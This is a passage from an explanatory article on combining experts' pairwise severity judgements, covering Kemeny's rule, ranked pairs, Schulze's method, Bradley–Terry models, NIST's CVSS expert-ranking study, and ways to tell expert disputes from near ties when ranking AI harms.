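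With three harms, two numbers per harm are always enough to fit the log-odds exactly. For the nine-expert panel, the log-odds are 0.69 for A over B, 1.25 for B over C and 0.22 for C over A. One set of arrows that fits them is (0, 1) for A, (−0.69, 0) for B and (0.22, −1.81) for C, and the extra arrow is (0.47, 0.81). Going anticlockwise from the extra arrow, we reach A at 90°, B at 180° and C at 277°, which gives the order A, B, C again. The method also gives the second-best order, here B, C, A, and how far it is behind the best.

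With 18 items, the method was about 8,400 times as fast as dynamic programming, once the two numbers for each item were known. That speed hardly matters for a panel that can wait a minute, but the method may be more useful for reducing noise. In simulations where the two-number description was correct, Liu and colleagues fitted it to noisy votes and ranked the items from the fit. In 86% of cases with 64 comparisons per pair, this ranking was closer, by their measure, to the best order for the true log-odds than the exact solution for the noisy votes was. An exact solution fits both the real pattern and the errors in the votes.

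Liu and colleagues also tested the method on 3,600 sets of comparisons in which AI judges had scored the answers of seven language models. About 35% of the sets contained a majority cycle. On these, the method's shortfall from the best possible score was 44% smaller than that of a Borda-style ranking. When there was no cycle, Copeland's and Schulze's methods did better. The method needs every pair to be compared, and it is unknown how well it would describe experts' judgements of harm.

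### Tied orders

Kemeny's rule sometimes finds several equally good orders. In the smallest version of Condorcet's paradox, three experts rank three harms in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each of these orders agrees with five of the experts' nine pairwise comparisons. Every harm comes first in one order, second in another and third in the remaining one, so the rule doesn't show which harm is worst.

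The nine-expert panel is close to a tie as well. If one of the four experts who rank the harms A, B, C swaps A and B, the vote between those two harms narrows to 5–4. The orders A, B, C and B, C, A then tie, with each matching 16 of the experts' comparisons. The two orders agree only that the grid attack is worse than the disinformation. The pathogen release is first in one and last in the other, so a program that printed only the first solution it found could badly mislead the organiser.

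To check for ties, the organiser can add a constraint to the integer program that excludes the order it just found, then run the program again. A second order with the same score is a tie, and one with a slightly lower score is a reason to be cautious about the first.

Ali and Meilă found multiple best orders in their web-search data, which combined only four rankings per search. They warn that when there is no consensus, a Kemeny ranking is too sensitive to small changes in the data to be meaningful. One such case is a panel of groups that agree internally but not with each other. If half the panel holds one order and the other half its exact reverse, every possible order is tied. Ali and Meilă suggest looking for such groups instead of publishing a single ranking.

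### Ranked pairs and Schulze's method

Two other voting rules also break cycles at their weak points, but neither adds up the margins it overrules. Both are quick to compute.

Ranked pairs, devised by the economist Nicolaus Tideman, works through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest. It accepts each one unless that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. For the nine-expert panel, the steps are:

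1. Accept B over C (margin 5).
2. Accept A over B (margin 3).
3. Reject C over A (margin 1), because it would complete a cycle.

The accepted majorities give the order A, B, C.

Markus Schulze's method compares chains of majorities, or paths. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) states that "the strength of a path is the strength of its weakest link". To compare two harms, the organiser finds the strongest path from each to the other and ranks the harm with the stronger path higher. *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024) calls these strengths beatpath strengths.

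| Pair | Strongest path from first to second | Strongest path from second to first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B: 3 | B→C→A: 1 |
| B and C | B→C: 5 | C→A→B: 1 |
| A and C | A→B→C: 3 | C→A: 1 |

The first harm has the stronger path in every row, so the order is again A, B, C. The five experts who judged C worse than A provide a direct path from C to A of strength 1, but the path from A to C through B has a strength of 3.

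Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Kemeny's rule always agree when there are three harms and no two margins are equal, because all three methods discard the weakest link of the cycle. They can differ when there are four or more harms. By Young and Levenglick's theorem, any rule that differs from Kemeny's must violate at least one of the theorem's three conditions.

### Near-duplicates

The main practical advantage of ranked pairs and Schulze's method is that near-duplicates can't distort the result. Suppose the organiser adds three slightly milder versions of the election disinformation, so C becomes C1, C2, C3 and C4. Each expert ranks the four together in that order and keeps the rest of their ranking the same.

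| Method | Original list | List with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny's rule | A, B, C | B, C1, C2, C3, C4, A |
| Ranked pairs | A, B, C | A, B, C1, C2, C3, C4 |
| Schulze's method | A, B, C | A, B, C1, C2, C3, C4 |
| Bradley–Terry | A and B tie, then C | C1, B, C2, A, C3, C4 |

Under Kemeny's rule, the pathogen release falls from first to last. Keeping it first would now mean overruling four majorities, one for each version of the disinformation, and their margins of 1 add up to 4. Putting it last means overruling only the majority for A over B, which has a margin of 3. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method compare margins without adding them up, so the number of versions makes no difference.

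The Bradley–Terry model does no better, because C1's 27 wins against its own near-duplicates are enough to put it at the top. An organiser using either this model or Kemeny's rule therefore has another reason to keep near-duplicates off the list. If people disagree about which items are duplicates, as they might with categories as broad as those in the Delphi study, also running ranked pairs would show whether the choice matters.

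### Choosing between Kemeny's rule and the Bradley–Terry model

Kemeny's rule and the Bradley–Terry model give the same order if the experts compare every pair equally often and the vote shares satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under these conditions, if a majority judges A worse than B, A's vote share against every other harm is at least as large as B's, so A has more wins in total. The Bradley–Terry model follows the order of total wins and Kemeny's rule follows the majorities, so both rank A above B.

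Kemeny's rule and the Bradley–Terry model can disagree when one harm beats another by majority vote but receives fewer votes across all comparisons. Young retells Condorcet's example of 81 voters and three candidates. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Kemeny's rule puts Peter first, but the Bradley–Terry model would put Paul first because he has more votes in total (109 to 101). Condorcet objected to ranking by total votes because votes about Jack should not affect the choice between Peter and Paul.

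The choice between Kemeny's rule and the Bradley–Terry model depends on why the experts disagree, as does the defence of the Borda order. If they hold different values, Condorcet's objection is persuasive and Kemeny's rule is better. If they are estimating the same severity, votes about a third harm are useful evidence, which favours the Bradley–Terry model.

Practical needs may decide the choice between Kemeny's rule and a model such as Bradley–Terry. Kemeny's rule produces only an order, so an organisation that needs severity scores has to use a model. The Bradley–Terry model also works better when comparisons are missing. With only 120 answers for 24 harms, Kemeny's rule would count most of the answered pairs as majorities with a margin of 1, and would probably find many orders tied for best.

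Unequal numbers of comparisons can affect both methods. If 90 experts compare C with A and split 50–40, that majority has a margin of 10 instead of 1. The ranking under Kemeny's rule then changes from A, B, C to B, C, A, the same order the Bradley–Terry model gives for those votes. Using percentages instead of counts would restore A, B, C under Kemeny's rule, but it would also give 90 answers no more weight than nine, even though they are better evidence.

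## What happened when security experts ordered vulnerabilities by severity?

The best-documented case of experts comparing harms two at a time is about software flaws, not AI. Twelve specialists each ordered 66 types of flaw by severity, and NIST published how long they took, how often they disagreed and how it merged their answers.

The twelve experts help to maintain the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10 and belongs to a non-profit, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). Version 3 describes a flaw by eight attributes. Four concern how easy an attack is, such as whether the attacker can work over a network or needs physical access to the machine. Three concern damage to the secrecy, integrity and availability of data and systems, and the last is whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. A flaw scores higher if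 it is easier to exploit, so CVSS severity covers more than how bad a harm would be if it occurred.

An equation turns the eight attributes into a score. It includes a term raised to the 15th power, and FIRST never explained the equation's form. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) examined whether the equation's scores matched the maintainers' own judgement.

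### Sorting 66 types of flaw

The eight attributes can combine in 2,496 ways to describe a flaw that does some damage. Mell and colleagues chose the 66 most common combinations, which covered 90% of the flaws scored under version 3.1 in the US National Vulnerability Database. They asked the experts to follow their own opinions instead of the existing scores, and to judge how severe each type of flaw is in general, not for any particular installation.

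A program showed each expert two types of vulnerability side by side. In one pair, both types lead to a total loss of secrecy, integrity and availability. An attacker needs existing user access to the machine to exploit the first, but can exploit the second remotely if a user does something to help. The expert chose one of five answers: much less severe, less severe, equal, more severe or much more severe.

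The program used a binary insertion sort. It kept the sorted types in a list of tiers and had the expert compare each new type with a representative of one tier. If the expert answered "equal", the new type joined that tier. Otherwise, the answer ruled out all the tiers on one side, and the program repeated the step with the remaining tiers until it found the new type's place. *The Generation of Software Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (Mell, 2021) describes an earlier trial in which the tool picked the first tier at random to spread the comparisons more evenly.

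Each expert made about 216 comparisons, a tenth of the 2,145 possible pairs. The program inferred the rest by assuming transitivity, so no expert's answers could contain a cycle. The task took 3.5 hours on average, or just under a minute per comparison, but times ranged from 43 minutes to just over eight hours.

### How much the experts disagreed

On average, two experts differed on 22.5% of the pairs of vulnerability types. They gave opposite orders on 14.4%, and on 8.1% only one expert rated the two types equal. Two random orders without ties would conflict on about half the pairs, so the experts agreed far more than chance would predict. But some pairs were easy because one type was at least as bad as the other on every attribute. The experts presumably disagreed more often on the pairs that required a trade-off.

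One expert answered every question backwards. This expert initially gave the opposite order to the others on 73.8% of pairs, and ranked flaws that let a remote attacker do total damage without logging in as the least severe. After Mell and colleagues reversed the expert's order and checked with the expert, the figure fell to 17.5%.

An organiser shouldn't reverse an expert's answers based on such a figure alone. In the nine-expert panel, the three experts who rank the harms B, C, A disagree with the largest group on two of the three pairs without having made a mistake. In the vulnerability study, the reversed answers were easy to recognise because hardly anyone would defend the order they produced.

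Another expert finished in 43 minutes and disagreed with the rest more than anyone else, giving the opposite order on 22.7% of pairs. The expert offered to repeat the task more carefully and took 48 minutes the second time. The second attempt still differed from the other experts' orders on 21.2% of pairs, which suggests that some of the disagreement was a real difference of opinion. But the two attempts also gave opposite orders on 13.3% of pairs, so much of it may have been inconsistency. Mell and colleagues ran the analysis with each attempt and with the two merged. The main results barely changed, and they kept the original attempt.

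The 2021 trial supports the same conclusion. Mell and two other researchers each sorted 65 types three times. Two attempts by the same person put a pair of types in opposite orders 58% as often as attempts by two different people did. For the expert who repeated the task in 2022, the figure was about 60%. People's inconsistency with themselves might therefore explain more than half of the disagreement between them, but the evidence is weak. The three researchers in the trial weren't experienced vulnerability analysts, and the expert who repeated the task was the fastest of the twelve.

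### Merging the twelve orders

To combine the orders, Mell and colleagues counted how many experts placed the first type in each pair above, level with or below the second. Their algorithm then works in four steps:

1. Take one vote for "more severe" and one for "less severe", and replace the two with a single vote for "equal". Repeat until all the remaining "more" and "less" votes point the same way.
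2. Choose the answer with the most votes. If "equal" ties with another answer, choose the other answer.
3. Sort the pairs by the number of votes for the chosen answer, from most to fewest. If two pairs tie, put the one with fewer opposed votes in the original count first.
4. Accept the answers in that order, dropping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted.

For example, four votes for "less", two for "equal" and four for "more" become six votes for "equal".

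The algorithm dropped 130 of the 2,145 relations (6.1%) and left 16 tiers, the largest containing 12 types. A dropped relation doesn't always indicate a majority cycle. If the chosen answers are that X equals Y, Y equals Z, and X is worse than Z, the algorithm has to drop one of them even though the majorities don't form a cycle. The number of tiers kept growing as Mell and colleagues added types to the analysis, so 16 isn't a fixed property of software flaws.

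Steps 3 and 4 closely resemble ranked pairs, which also accepts the strongest results first and skips any that would complete a cycle. But ranked pairs measures strength by the majority margin and never turns a disagreement into an equality. This changes the result for the nine-expert panel, in which A is the pathogen release, B the grid attack and C the election disinformation.

| Pair | Original votes | After conversion | Chosen answer | Strength |
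|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 7 for B, 2 for C | 5 for B, 2 equal | B is worse | 5 |
| C and A | 5 for C, 4 for A | 1 for C, 4 equal | Equal | 4 |
| A and B | 6 for A, 3 for B | 3 for A, 3 equal | A is worse | 3 |

The algorithm first accepts that B is worse than C, then that C and A are equal. Together these imply that B is worse than A, so it discards the 6–3 majority that judged A worse than B. The grid attack (B) therefore ranks first, with A and C tied below it. Ranked pairs instead gives the order A, B, C.

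### Treating a dispute as a tie

The 5–4 vote between C and A is the closest of the three, yet the conversion makes it stronger than the 6–3 vote. If nobody answers "equal", any majority smaller than two-thirds turns into an equality. On a panel of twelve, a 6–6 split becomes an equality of strength 6, while an 8–4 majority has a strength of only 4, so the algorithm gives the even split priority.

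Mell and colleagues argue that if experts can't agree which of two flaws is worse, the flaws are probably so close in severity that they should count as equal. They acknowledge that the conversion makes equalities look more certain, but note that it can add at most half the total number of votes. They decided against sorting the pairs by the original votes because conflicting votes aren't a sign of certainty. That is a good reason not to trust either side of a 6–6 split, but it doesn't justify treating the equality as well supported.

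Their argument is reasonable if the experts apply the same standard and make random errors, as they may have done for many of these flaws, but it fails if the experts hold firm and opposite views. On the nine-expert panel, the five members who put the disinformation above the pathogen release and the four who put it below might all consider the difference enormous. The merged order ranks the two harms as equal, though nobody on the panel thinks they are, and an official who relied on it might treat them alike. Other methods are needed to distinguish ties that reflect agreement from ties that reflect a dispute.

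The version of the algorithm in the 2021 trial handled ties more cautiously. If "equal" tied with another answer, it marked the pair as disputed and left it out. This happened to 121 of the 2,080 pairs, and the algorithm dropped another 219 for contradicting stronger results. Leaving pairs out can produce a partial order. When a privacy specialist sorted 100 privacy controls twice, the merged result didn't fully place four of them. Mell wanted a simple priority list, so he assigned each of the four to a tier using a rule he called imperfect.

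### Did the official scores match the experts' order?

To test the CVSS equation, Mell and colleagues looked for scores that agreed with the merged order and were as close as possible to the official ones. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average. A second search minimised the largest difference instead of the average, and no score differed by more than 0.4 points. Sixty-five of the 66 types stayed in the same severity band, such as "high" or "critical".

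Leaving out each expert in turn still gave an average difference of 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.02. But any two of these eleven-member panels share ten experts, so their results were bound to be similar. The jackknife, the usual correction for this overlap, would make the uncertainty about three times as large, which is still small on a ten-point scale.

The result supports using the equation to reproduce its maintainers' order, at least for common flaws. It is weaker evidence that the order is right. The experts already knew the system and may not have ignored its scores, as they were asked to. Mell also concedes that nobody can generally prove such an order accurate, because there is no independent measure of severity to compare it with. Mell and colleagues consider the equation's arithmetic, which adds and multiplies numbers assigned to categories, mostly invalid, but acceptable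 if people use the scores only to rank flaws.

### Ordering 270 groups for version 4.0

The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how FIRST used expert comparisons to build the next version of CVSS, released the same year. Version 4.0 has more attributes, including whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and how much the affected organisation depends on the system. The attributes can combine in about 15 million ways, far too many for experts to compare.

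The maintainers therefore grouped the combinations before asking the experts anything. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification divides the attributes into sets and gives each set a few levels of severity. For example, access to the target has three levels, and the top one is for attacks that work over a network without an account or help from a user. Multiplying the numbers of levels gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 groups, where the 5 comes from two overlapping sets taken together.

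Experts then compared representatives of the groups, and FIRST used Elo ratings to turn their answers into an order. Elo ratings follow the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model in different units. With the standard chess settings, a lead of 100 points means that an expert has a 64% chance of judging the higher-rated group more severe. Unlike NIST's merging algorithm, which turns disputes into ties, Elo will normally still put one group ahead when experts are almost evenly split, though the two ratings will usually be similar.

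FIRST believes the order is stable because members who tried different settings for the algorithm tended to settle on similar ones. This suggests the choice of settings is sound, but it doesn't show whether a different panel would produce the same order. The guide also omits how many experts took part, how many comparisons they made and how often they disagreed. The 270 groups form 36,315 pairs, which would take one person nearly 600 hours at the pace of the NIST study, so each expert presumably judged only a small share. The NIST study of 66 types is much better documented, but the version 4.0 order affects official scores more directly.

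The comparisons alone couldn't supply the severity boundaries, which FIRST set in a separate step. It asked the 30 or more members of the maintaining group to mark where low, medium, high and critical severity should begin in the finished order. Five replied, and FIRST averaged their marks. It kept each band's score range from version 3, so "critical" still means 9.0 to 10.0.

The 270 groups share only 100 possible scores above zero, so FIRST gave groups with similar Elo ratings the same score. It then adjusted scores within each group, so that the most severe combination gets the group's full score and milder ones get slightly less. As a result, the mildest flaws in one group can score below the worst flaws in the next group down. FIRST defends this overlap by arguing that a small gap in Elo ratings means a number of experts disagreed with the order.

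*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses version 4.0 scores to rate security risks in add-on skills for AI agents. The ratings cover only security flaws, not the wider harms of AI.

The same score can indicate different levels of severity in different versions of a scoring system. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compared the scores of 113 flaws under versions 2 and 3 of CVSS. The average rose from 6.37 to 7.55, but the standard deviation fell from 2.25 to 1.50, so the scores didn't all rise by the same amount.

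### What carries over to AI harms

The sorting procedure would work for AI harms. Binary insertion sort and merge sort each need at most 89 questions to rank 24 harms, which would take about an hour and a half at the security experts' pace. A panel could also use the same checks for reversed answers and have experts repeat the task. Mell suggests that each expert complete it three times.

The main difficulty is that AI hazards lack the fixed set of attributes that software flaws share. Experts comparing two flaws can ignore every attribute on which the flaws match and concentrate on the rest. Experts comparing a pathogen release with a grid attack or election disinformation would have to decide for themselves which consequences matter, and might disagree much more than the security experts did.

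Shared attributes also let CVSS score flaws that no expert has compared. FIRST could extend 270 judgements to 15 million combinations because it assumed that flaws in the same group were similar enough. A ranking of 24 AI harms provides no score for a 25th, so the experts would have to place each new harm. An organiser could imitate CVSS by describing AI harms by deaths, financial losses and recovery time, but choosing those attributes and dividing them into levels would settle part of the severity question before the experts had compared any harms.

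## How can a dispute between experts be told from a near tie?

If ten experts split 5–5 over which of two harms is worse, they may all find the harms about equally bad, or they may form two camps that are certain of opposite answers. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled votes gives the harms equal scores in both cases. NIST's merging algorithm treats such a split as an equality, while one baseline method in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which studies comparisons of AI answers, treats a small gap between scores as a sign of disagreement. Either interpretation can be wrong, because vote totals don't show which experts gave which answers.

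### Ten experts, two explanations

Suppose two panels of ten experts compare the pathogen release (A), the grid attack (B) and the election disinformation (C). On the first panel, every expert finds the three harms equally severe and guesses when forced to choose. The guesses happen to split 5–5 on every pair. On the second panel, five experts count deaths and rank the harms A, B, C. The other five care most about honest government and rank them C, B, A. The votes again split 5–5 on every pair.

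| Check | Ten experts who are guessing | Two camps of five |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when asked again | About half the time | Nearly always |
| "Equal", if it is an option | Often | Rarely |
| "Much worse", if it is an option | Rarely | Often, in both directions |
| Experts who place B between A and C | About five | All ten |

The last check uses the existing answers to see whether an expert's answer on one pair helps to predict their answer on another. If it does, the experts probably aren't just guessing. Everyone in the two camps places B in the middle, judging either A worse than B and B worse than C, or the reverse of both. If ten experts guessed on each pair, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance that all of them did this.

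Repeating the questions also helps tell a dispute from a near tie. If all ten experts answer the three pairs again, guessers should match their earlier answers about 15 times out of 30. Camp members who follow their own order 90% of the time should match about 25 times. Guessers would match 24 or more times only about once in 1,400 tries.

Confidence ratings are less reliable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They chose the same side in only 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better", and in 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". With just 75 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

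An "equal" option helps only if the experts use it in similar ways, and the painting experts in an earlier study used it very differently. The best check is to compare the number of "equal" answers across pairs. If the same experts often answer "equal" on other close pairs but never on A and C, the 5–5 split on A and C is probably a dispute.

Rewording a question can reveal unstable opinions that repeating it might miss. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines data from people who rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, including three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request.

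As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, people who interpret a criterion differently can each apply their own interpretation consistently, so consistent answers don't guarantee that experts are answering the same question. Two experts might disagree about "severity" because one includes long-term effects and the other doesn't. To find this out, the organiser has to ask them what they took the word to mean.

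### Kendall's coefficient of agreement

Kendall and Babington Smith, who devised the coefficient of consistency for one expert's answers, also devised a coefficient of agreement for a whole panel:

u = 2S / (C(m, 2) × C(n, 2)) − 1

Here m is the number of experts and n the number of harms. To find S, the organiser takes each pair of harms, counts the pairs of experts who gave the same answer, and adds up the counts. The coefficient is 1 if the experts agree on everything and averages 0 if they guess. Its minimum is −1/(m − 1) for an even number of experts and −1/m for an odd number, because three or more people can't all disagree with one another about which of two harms is worse.

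When ten experts split 5–5, each side contains 10 pairs of experts who agree, so 20 of the 45 possible pairs agree. With three pairs of harms, S is 60 and u is 120/135 − 1 = −0.11, the lowest possible value for ten experts. Both panels get this result, because u depends only on the vote totals. (The nine-expert panel scores 0.04.)

The organiser can tell the two panels apart by calculating agreement for each pair of experts instead. In the panel with two camps, 20 pairs of experts agree on all three comparisons and the other 25 agree on none. In a panel of guessers whose votes split 5–5, only about 12 of the 45 pairs would agree on all three or on none. The contrast would be clearer with a longer list of harms.

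### Weighting experts by reliability

One family of models assumes that experts disagree because some are less reliable than others. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model called Crowd-BT for combining the answers of paid online workers. It gives each person k a reliability ηk, the probability that they report the true order of a pair. If pij is the Bradley–Terry probability that i is worse than j, then

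P(expert k judges i worse than j) = ηk pij + (1 − ηk)(1 − pij)

When η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When η is 0.5, the person's answers are random and don't affect the scores. When η is 0, the model treats all the person's answers as backwards and reverses them. The model would probably have detected the security expert in the NIST study who answered every question the wrong way round.

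Chen and colleagues' model worked well when most people were reliable. In simulations where the average worker was right two-thirds of the time, it put 86.9% of pairs in the correct order, compared with 80.0% for the ordinary model. The gain was smaller in a real test, where 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read and the model raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.8%.

But Crowd-BT can seriously misrepresent a minority. Suppose seven experts rank the harms A, B, C and three rank them C, B, A. The model can fit every answer by giving the seven a reliability of 1 and the three a reliability of 0. It then reverses the three experts' answers and produces the same scores as if all ten had agreed on A, B, C, even though the three might have better reasons than the seven.

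We can't tell from the votes alone which group is reliable, because changing the sign of every score and replacing each η with 1 − η gives exactly the same probabilities. The model's ranking normally matches the majority view only because the fitting procedure starts from the assumption that everyone is reliable. In simulations where the average worker was right a third of the time, this starting point put 10.9% of pairs in the correct order. Starting instead from each worker's results on five "gold" pairs with known answers raised the figure to 89.7%.

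For AI harms, nobody knows the correct answers to the disputed pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that organisers without an answer key can use pairs on which at least 90% of people agree. That could work for a severity panel if the organiser also estimated each expert's reliability only from those pairs. An expert would then lose influence for judging a misdirected email worse than an epidemic, but not for taking a side on a disputed pair, such as judging disinformation worse than a pathogen release. The organiser would still not know who is right about the disputed pair.

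Newer models often measure reliability by how sharply a person distinguishes between items. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several such models, which give little weight to people whose answers look nearly random. If these models can't assign negative reliability, they ignore a consistent minority's answers instead of reversing them. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also estimates each rater's quality, and would have the same problem if it treated a rater's unusual values as poor quality.

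Removing inconsistent raters can also shift the result in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They interpret this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But the scale could partly explain it, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. An organiser who filters experts should therefore check whether the filter removes more of one camp than another.

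### Scores that vary between experts

Another approach lets each expert have their own severity scores, spread around a panel average:

log-odds that expert k judges i worse than j = (μi + bki) − (μj + bkj)

The average severity of harm i is μi, and bki is expert k's difference from that average. In the model, these differences usually follow a normal distribution, with a spread estimated for each harm. For both ten-expert panels, the averages would be equal. The spread would be near zero for the guessers but large for the two camps, at least for A and C.

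*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses a model with parameters for each annotator to combine clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare. The model smooths the answers but keeps differences between clinicians. In a small panel, however, each expert's scores are based on only a few answers, so they depend heavily on the prior. A normal distribution also fits a panel split into two camps poorly, because it places most experts near the average, where there are none.

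Average scores can rank harms differently from pooled votes. Suppose six of ten experts score A two units above C, so each chooses A 88% of the time. The other four score C four units above A, so each chooses C 98% of the time. A wins about 54% of the pooled votes, but C's average score is 0.4 higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that one can't, in general, recover the order of the average scores from pooled votes. Aiyer and Shao (2026) avoid this problem in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* by using each person's repeated answers to estimate how strongly that person prefers one harm to the other.

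A person who picks A every time would have an infinite estimated lead for A. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods avoids this by estimating the lead from harmonic numbers, where Hn = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. If someone picks A in w of d repeats, the estimate is

Hw − H(d−w)

If someone picks A in three of four repeats, the estimate is 1.83 − 1 = 0.83, and if they pick it all four times, the estimate is 2.08. The estimate is too small on average for people with strong views, but the error shrinks quickly with more repeats. For someone who picks A 90% of the time, the true log-odds are 2.20, while the estimate averages 1.61 with four repeats and 2.01 with ten.

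With the best methods, the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two items' average scores. Averaging each person's constrained best-fit scores can require a number that grows with 1/Δ², so a gap a tenth as large can require 100 times as many repeats. Both results assume that repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful if experts remember their earlier answers. They also assume that a given difference in severity leads everyone to the same odds of choosing one item over the other, which no number of repeats can check.

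### Finding camps with mixture models

A mixture model assumes that the panel contains a few camps, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give the formula as

P(i judged worse than j) = Σh ωh / (1 + exp(−(θi(h) − θj(h))))

where ωh is camp h's share of the panel and θi(h) is the score it gives harm i. A common way to fit the model has four steps:

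1. Guess a set of scores for each camp.
2. Use all of an expert's answers to calculate the probability that the expert belongs to each camp.
3. Refit each camp's scores, weighting every expert by that probability, and update the camp sizes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For the panel with two camps, this process soon separates the experts who rank A first from those who rank C first. If each camp follows its own order almost without error, the panel's 30 answers are about a million times as probable under the two-camp model as under guessing, which is strong evidence for camps even allowing for the model's extra parameters. For the panel of guessers, adding a second camp would normally improve the fit much less.

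The organiser needs a record of who gave each answer. Vote shares alone provide only n(n − 1)/2 numbers for n harms, one for each pair, while two camps have 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 score differences for each camp, plus the share of experts in one of them. Three harms give 3 vote shares for 5 unknowns and four give 6 for 7, so there is no unique answer. Five harms give 10 for 9, and Fang and colleagues report a proof that five or more are generally enough to identify two camps if the organiser has the true vote share for every pair, although exceptions exist. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies these conditions. A panel of ten gives only rough estimates of the true shares, so the organiser would still need the individual records.

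Researchers have used mixture models to group people by their comparisons for over a decade, as in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). But the result can depend on the starting point, so the organiser should try many. The organiser also has to choose the number of camps, and with enough of them, each expert can end up in a separate camp. The model may also split a panel into two camps even when opinions vary smoothly from one extreme to the other. A convincing camp should also predict its members' answers to questions left out of the fit.

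### Why experts disagree about AI harms

Experts may disagree because they put different weights on deaths, rights and institutions. Some ranking methods build in such weights. In *AI Harmonics* (2025), the severity of a harm depends partly on who suffers it. The order used in its experiments puts artists and content creators at the bottom, workers in the middle, and the general public at the top. Anyone who disagreed with that order could reject the final ranking without disputing the facts of any incident.

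For *PluriHarms* (2026), the source of the prompt ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed, 100 people rated 150 prompts. Raters' education and previous experience of toxic content helped to explain who disagreed, and these effects depended on what the prompt was about. Such systematic differences make it harder to dismiss all disagreement as noise, although these raters weren't experts on AI harms.

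Experts may also picture different events. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi panel members may have imagined different routes from the same risk to a catastrophe. The panel disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing unintended goals) and power centralisation, than about risks with them, such as cybercrime. Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, but evidence alone can't settle value judgements such as how many deaths are as bad as the loss of democracy.

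A third source is professional background. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
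| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |

Field identifies two world views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who held the first view knew less about AI safety research. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to study its safety, so the survey doesn't show that reading more would make experts worry more. It had a 10% response rate and included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship. Field infers the two views from correlations between beliefs, some as low as 0.25, so they may be the ends of a range of opinion rather than separate camps.

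The makeup of a panel affects which view has a majority. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, to find out whether the public debate represents their opinions. Karanam, a member of the team, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threats were not most researchers' main worry. A panel of safety specialists might rank the same harms very differently.

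Experts and the public also weigh risks differently. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to evaluate possible effects of AI. In their overall judgements, the public gave risks half as much weight as benefits, while the experts gave risks a third as much weight as benefits.

These surveys are only indirect evidence about severity, because most of their questions are about likelihood, worry or overall attitudes. Two experts who disagree about whether an AI system will ever escape human control might agree about how bad an escape would be.

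### Ranking by one criterion at a time

To find out whether a dispute is about weights, the organiser can ask the ten experts to compare the three harms separately on each criterion, such as deaths and damage to democratic government. If all ten rank the harms A, B, C by deaths and C, B, A by damage to government, they agree on the facts and disagree only about which criterion matters more. If they still split 5–5 when asked only about deaths, they probably disagree about the facts or are picturing different events. The organiser can then give them better evidence or a more precise description of each harm.

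Separate rankings also show which conclusions don't depend on the weights. A harm that is worse on every criterion should rank higher overall, whichever camp is right. The order of the remaining pairs depends on the weights, and the organiser can calculate the weights at which it changes. Suppose harms A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0 for deaths, and 0, 1 and 2 for damage to government. A comes first if deaths get more than half the weight, and C comes first if deaths get less.

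This calculation requires both scales to have comparable units, which Bradley–Terry scores don't have on their own. If the panel agrees more about deaths than about democracy, the gaps between scores for deaths will be larger, and deaths will count for more than their stated weight. Separate rankings also multiply the work, and a long list of criteria can count the same harm twice, for example as both a loss of privacy and a violation of rights.

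### Discussion without conformity

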